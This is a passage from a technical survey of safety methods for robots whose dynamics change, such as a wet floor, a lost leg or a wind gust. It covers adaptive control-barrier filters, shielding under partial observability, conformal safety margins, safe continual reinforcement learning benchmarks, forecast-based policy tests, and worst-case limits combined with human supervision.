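The worst-case filter stayed safe only because the drone flew out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. This is weak evidence against worst-case design in general, because that filter could adjust only the total thrust, while the adaptive filters could also tilt the drone around obstacles. With the other adaptive filters, the drone collided only after the program found no command that satisfied the barrier condition and used the unfiltered command instead. A safer fallback might have prevented some of these collisions.

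The method also worked on a small physical drone that flew past an obstacle while a fan pushed it sideways. The drone stayed safe in all eight runs, but the drone crossed the safety boundary in six of eight runs when the same filter used a fixed model.

AL-Sunni and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the robot safe under four conditions. At least one candidate model must not overestimate how safe the robot is under the true dynamics, and the filter must retain that model. A permitted command must exist at every step. The change in dynamics must not itself make the robot's situation unsafe. This last condition fails if the robot drives from a dry floor onto a wet one at 2 m/s with 0.4 m clear ahead. It could have stopped within that distance on the dry floor, but it can't on the wet one, even if the filter has the correct value for the new friction.

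### Dangers the robot cannot see

A shield also requires the robot's current state, which may be hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) handles this by tracking the belief support, the set of all states the robot could be in. The shield allows an action only if the action is safe from every state in that set. It ignores probabilities, so a state with a one in a million chance counts as much as a likely one.

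Suppose a robot is in a corridor where panel 1 is a door, panel 2 is a wall and panel 3 is another door. Turning left is safe at panels 1 and 2, but at panel 3 it leads onto a staircase. According to the shield's model, a command to advance moves the robot one panel or, if the wheels slip, none. The robot starts at panel 1 and advances, so it should now be at panel 1 or 2. It detects a door, which leaves only panel 1, and the shield allows a left turn. But the floor is wet, and the robot has slid two panels to panel 3, where turning left takes it onto the staircase.

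If the model had included the slide, the possible panels would have been 1 and 3, and the shield would have blocked the turn. The shield would not have needed the slide's probability. Carr and colleagues proved that a shield meant only to avoid forbidden states remains valid if the model includes transitions that never happen. Such a shield can fail if the model omits a transition that does happen. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model has to list exactly the transitions that are possible.

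They tested shields in six simulated grid worlds, where robots had to avoid traps, other robots or running out of fuel. These are the average numbers of violations with REINFORCE, a basic policy-learning algorithm, over 5,000 episodes with at most one violation each:

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
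| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, because the shield's model matched the simulated world. Shielding also helped the robots learn. In a maze of traps, a robot acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, while one acting at random with a shield reached the exit after about 47.

The violations after sudden removal show a risk for robots whose dynamics change. A policy trained behind a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocks, so the policy offers little protection if the shield's model becomes wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a related problem, policy–filter mismatch, in which the robot carries out a different action from the one its policy chose. Many methods do not account for this mismatch in training.

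Designers can rarely list everything that can happen to a physical robot. The proof about the tissue-retraction policy also depended on accurate organ positions. Work on such shields continues, for example in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), but a shield cannot account for a transition that its designers left out of the model.

### Error margins based on the past

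A safety margin can allow for errors in the robot's model, but the margin may be wrong too. The friction estimate of 0.75 had a standard error of about 0.003. Allowing for three standard errors raises the expected stopping distance by about 3 mm, but the robot needs another 41 cm to stop.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead set the safety margin from recent prediction errors. Their model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions learned beforehand, and recent movements determine the weights. The shield predicts the result of several possible actions, subtracts this margin, and blocks any action that could then be unsafe.

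The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to bound future ones. With 100 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2%, the margin is the 99th smallest error. If the next error comes from the same distribution, it exceeds the margin at most 2% of the time. If all 100 errors were under 1 cm on a dry floor, the margin is also under 1 cm, which is too small when the floor gets wet and the errors jump to 5 cm. The adaptive version of the method widens the margin after errors exceed it, but only after the robot has acted on at least one bad prediction.

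Kwon and colleagues proved that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure rate of the predictions, and $\bar\epsilon$ allows for times when the shield cannot choose a safe action. When no action passes the test, the shield uses the one with the best score. With $\delta = 0.02$ and $\bar\epsilon = 0$, the limit is 2%, or two unsafe steps per second for a robot that issues 100 commands a second. The bound assumes that the margins keep their stated failure rate, but a sudden change can break this assumption.

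The shield usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, because errors build up in longer predictions. The robot on the wet floor would need 68 steps to stop, so a short prediction can protect it only if the definition of danger accounts for stopping distance, as it does in the racing filter.

In simulation, the method generally balanced reward and safety better than six other algorithms, even though those algorithms had access to the true physical parameters. This advantage held for parameters outside the training range. The paper still warns of "false confidence" when the training data cover extreme dynamics poorly, and recommends using the shield as one of several layers of protection.

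### Staying safe while learning

Adapting can also make a robot dangerous, because even a classical adaptive controller takes time to correct its estimates. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) therefore applies the safety filter to a known reference system and adds a margin for how far the real machine may deviate from that system during adaptation.

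Reinforcement learning has no such reference system. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues studied what happens to safety when robots keep learning, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. They used three simulated benchmarks:

- A two-legged runner, the HalfCheetah, has to run as far as possible without exceeding 3.21 m/s. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back, for a total of eight stages.
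- A four-legged ant has a limit of 2.62 m/s and loses both front legs or both back legs on the same schedule.
- A robot arm turns off a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three tasks. It practices each for two million steps at a time. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The team compared eight methods. Ordinary PPO ignores costs. CPO restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within the limit, while PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID adjust a penalty on the cost. Two methods aim to prevent catastrophic forgetting. One replays old experience, and the other, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), discourages changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks:

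$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the training loss on the new task, $\theta_i^*$ is a weight's value after the earlier task, $F_i$ measures that weight's importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The team's methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, extend elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. CF-EWC gives less protection to weights that were important when the cost was high, so that unsafe behavior is easier to unlearn.

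These are the averages for the HalfCheetah over five training runs. Forgetting is the drop in reward when the robot returns to an earlier condition, as a share of what it had gained by learning there:

| Method | Reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 |
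| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 |

CPO reduced the cost by 93% compared with PPO but forgot more than twice as much. EWC forgot less than CPO, but its cost was almost as high as PPO's. Coursey and colleagues conclude that satisfying constraints and retaining skills are fundamentally in tension. On this benchmark, however, CPPO-PID had a low cost and forgot no more than PPO, and Safe EWC did better than CPPO-PID on both measures. Replay's low cost is less impressive because its robot had hardly learned to run and so rarely exceeded the speed limit.

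The ant results were similar. Safe EWC had a much lower cost than PPO (312 compared with 9,181) but earned 18% less reward. Only CPO showed much forgetting, with a score of 0.30, partly because most of the other methods were still improving late in training.

The coffee mug was harder to protect:

| Method | Task success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
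| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

Every method with a cost below 60,000 succeeded less than 15% of the time. Low forgetting is weak evidence of retention for these methods, because they had learned little. Costs also varied widely, with PPO's standard deviation more than twice its average, so small differences between methods are not informative.

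The clearest evidence against the fourth premise comes from the moments when the task changed. CPO's cost jumped when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it later returned to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. CPO had probably learned to avoid the mug as part of each movement, and lost that ability as it learned the next one. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but completed few of the tasks.

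A further test shows that a safety term can have no effect. The team added the cost to the network's training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the published results are identical to those of EWC with no cost term. The paper suggests the term was too weak, but the exact match suggests that the term did not change the updates, perhaps because the recorded costs do not depend directly on the network's weights.

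All these experiments were simulated, and the methods were notified of every change. The changes were also drastic, so the study provides little evidence about slow wear. The constraints were soft, so they had to hold only on average. In the two running tasks, a policy that copes badly with damage is usually slow and therefore counts as safe, whereas a physical robot with a missing leg might fall on someone.

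### Testing a policy against the future

A robot can also limit the danger of learning by testing each new policy before using it. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) bases this test on forecasts of future performance. Suppose a new policy's estimated returns over three periods were 12, 10 and 8, while the existing policy earned 7 each time. The new policy's average is higher, 10 against 7, but if its returns keep falling by 2 each period, the next will be 6, so the robot should keep the old policy.

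Their method, SPIN, works in four steps:

1. It divides past data into one part for finding a new policy and another for testing it.
2. It estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode, giving more weight to actions that this policy would choose more often. In a task with one decision, if the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.8, that return counts 1.6 times.
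3. It fits a trend to these estimates and forecasts future returns for both policies, with a confidence interval for each.
4. It accepts the new policy only if the lower end of its interval is above the upper end of the existing policy's interval.

The method assumes that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, such as a sum of regular waves, plus independent noise. This assumption may suit a motor or battery that wears slowly, but it excludes sudden damage, new sensors and new tasks. The change must also not result from the robot's own actions, so the method does not cover a robot that wears itself out by running.

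Assuming that the dynamics change slowly would not be enough. Suppose the discount is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and half a percentage point of transition probability can shift between episodes. Chandak and colleagues' bound then allows a policy's return to change by up to 99, when the full range of returns is −100 to 100. They therefore assume that performance itself changes smoothly.

They tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system whose users' interests changed with the seasons. The target was to do worse than the existing policy at most 5% of the time:

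| Method | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

SPIN stayed close to the target, missing it slightly when change was faster. The test that assumed stationarity failed most often when change was slow, because it wrongly accepted new policies with high confidence. When change was fast, returns varied so much that this test rarely had enough evidence to accept a new policy. SPIN also stayed near the target in a simulation of diabetes treatment, but the study did not include robots.

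"Safe" here means no worse than the existing policy. If a wet floor has made the existing policy dangerous, rejecting every new policy leaves the robot dangerous.

### Worst-case design, adaptation and human supervision

A robot designed for the worst case does not have to detect when conditions change. The designer chooses limits for friction, load or wind and makes the robot safe anywhere within them. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) prove that their system stays safe under disturbances of limited size and recovers if it starts outside the safe region. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in a humanoid's model. In simulation, its filter kept the robot's feet apart in a movement where they overlapped by more than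 3 cm without it. The comparison was with no filter, so it does not show how much the allowance for errors contributed.

Allowing for slippery floors makes the robot slower even on dry ones. With 0.4 m clear ahead, a robot on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 could drive at 2.5 m/s and still stop in time. If it must always be able to stop on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3, its limit is 1.5 m/s, and if it must be able to stop on oil, with a coefficient of 0.05, the limit is 0.6 m/s.

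Adaptation lets the robot drive faster on a dry floor, but the robot has to detect a wet floor in time. If detection takes 0.1 seconds at 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.2 m before it starts braking and another 0.68 m before it stops. At a steady speed, it may not detect the change at all, because its wheels use little of the available grip. A filter that keeps every plausible model then has to be as cautious as a worst-case filter. The robot could tap its brakes to test the grip, but the next stretch of floor might still be different.

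Worst-case limits and adaptation therefore work best together. Worst-case limits should cover changes that could happen before the robot can detect them, and adaptation can relax other limits once the robot has evidence to justify it. The robot is still exposed to changes that neither method was designed to handle.

An emergency stop with its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes protects against some of these failures, because a faulty policy or a wrong friction estimate cannot disable it. But it cannot shorten the 0.68 m that the robot needs to stop on a wet floor. Stopping must also be safe. A wheeled robot can usually stand still safely, but a walking robot that loses power may fall, and a surgical instrument that freezes while holding tissue may pull on it as the patient breathes.

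Human supervisors can recognize dangers that no designer listed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) describes a robot that asks a person to intervene when its policy is uncertain, and methods that switch to a recovery policy when the estimated risk is high. Asking for help relies on the third premise, because a robot that is confidently wrong, like the one that mistook a loss of wheel power for a wet floor, will not ask.

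A supervisor who watches continuously does not depend on the robot's request, but may react too slowly. If the person takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 2 m/s travels one meter before it starts to brake. Supervision suits slow work, such as the rabbit operations in which a surgeon could take over at any moment.

The most dependable protection for a fast robot near people is therefore a speed or force limit that lets it stop even in the worst conditions its designers consider plausible. At 1.5 m/s with 0.4 m of clearance, the robot can stop before the shelf on the wet floor even if its friction estimate is wrong, as long as it starts braking immediately.
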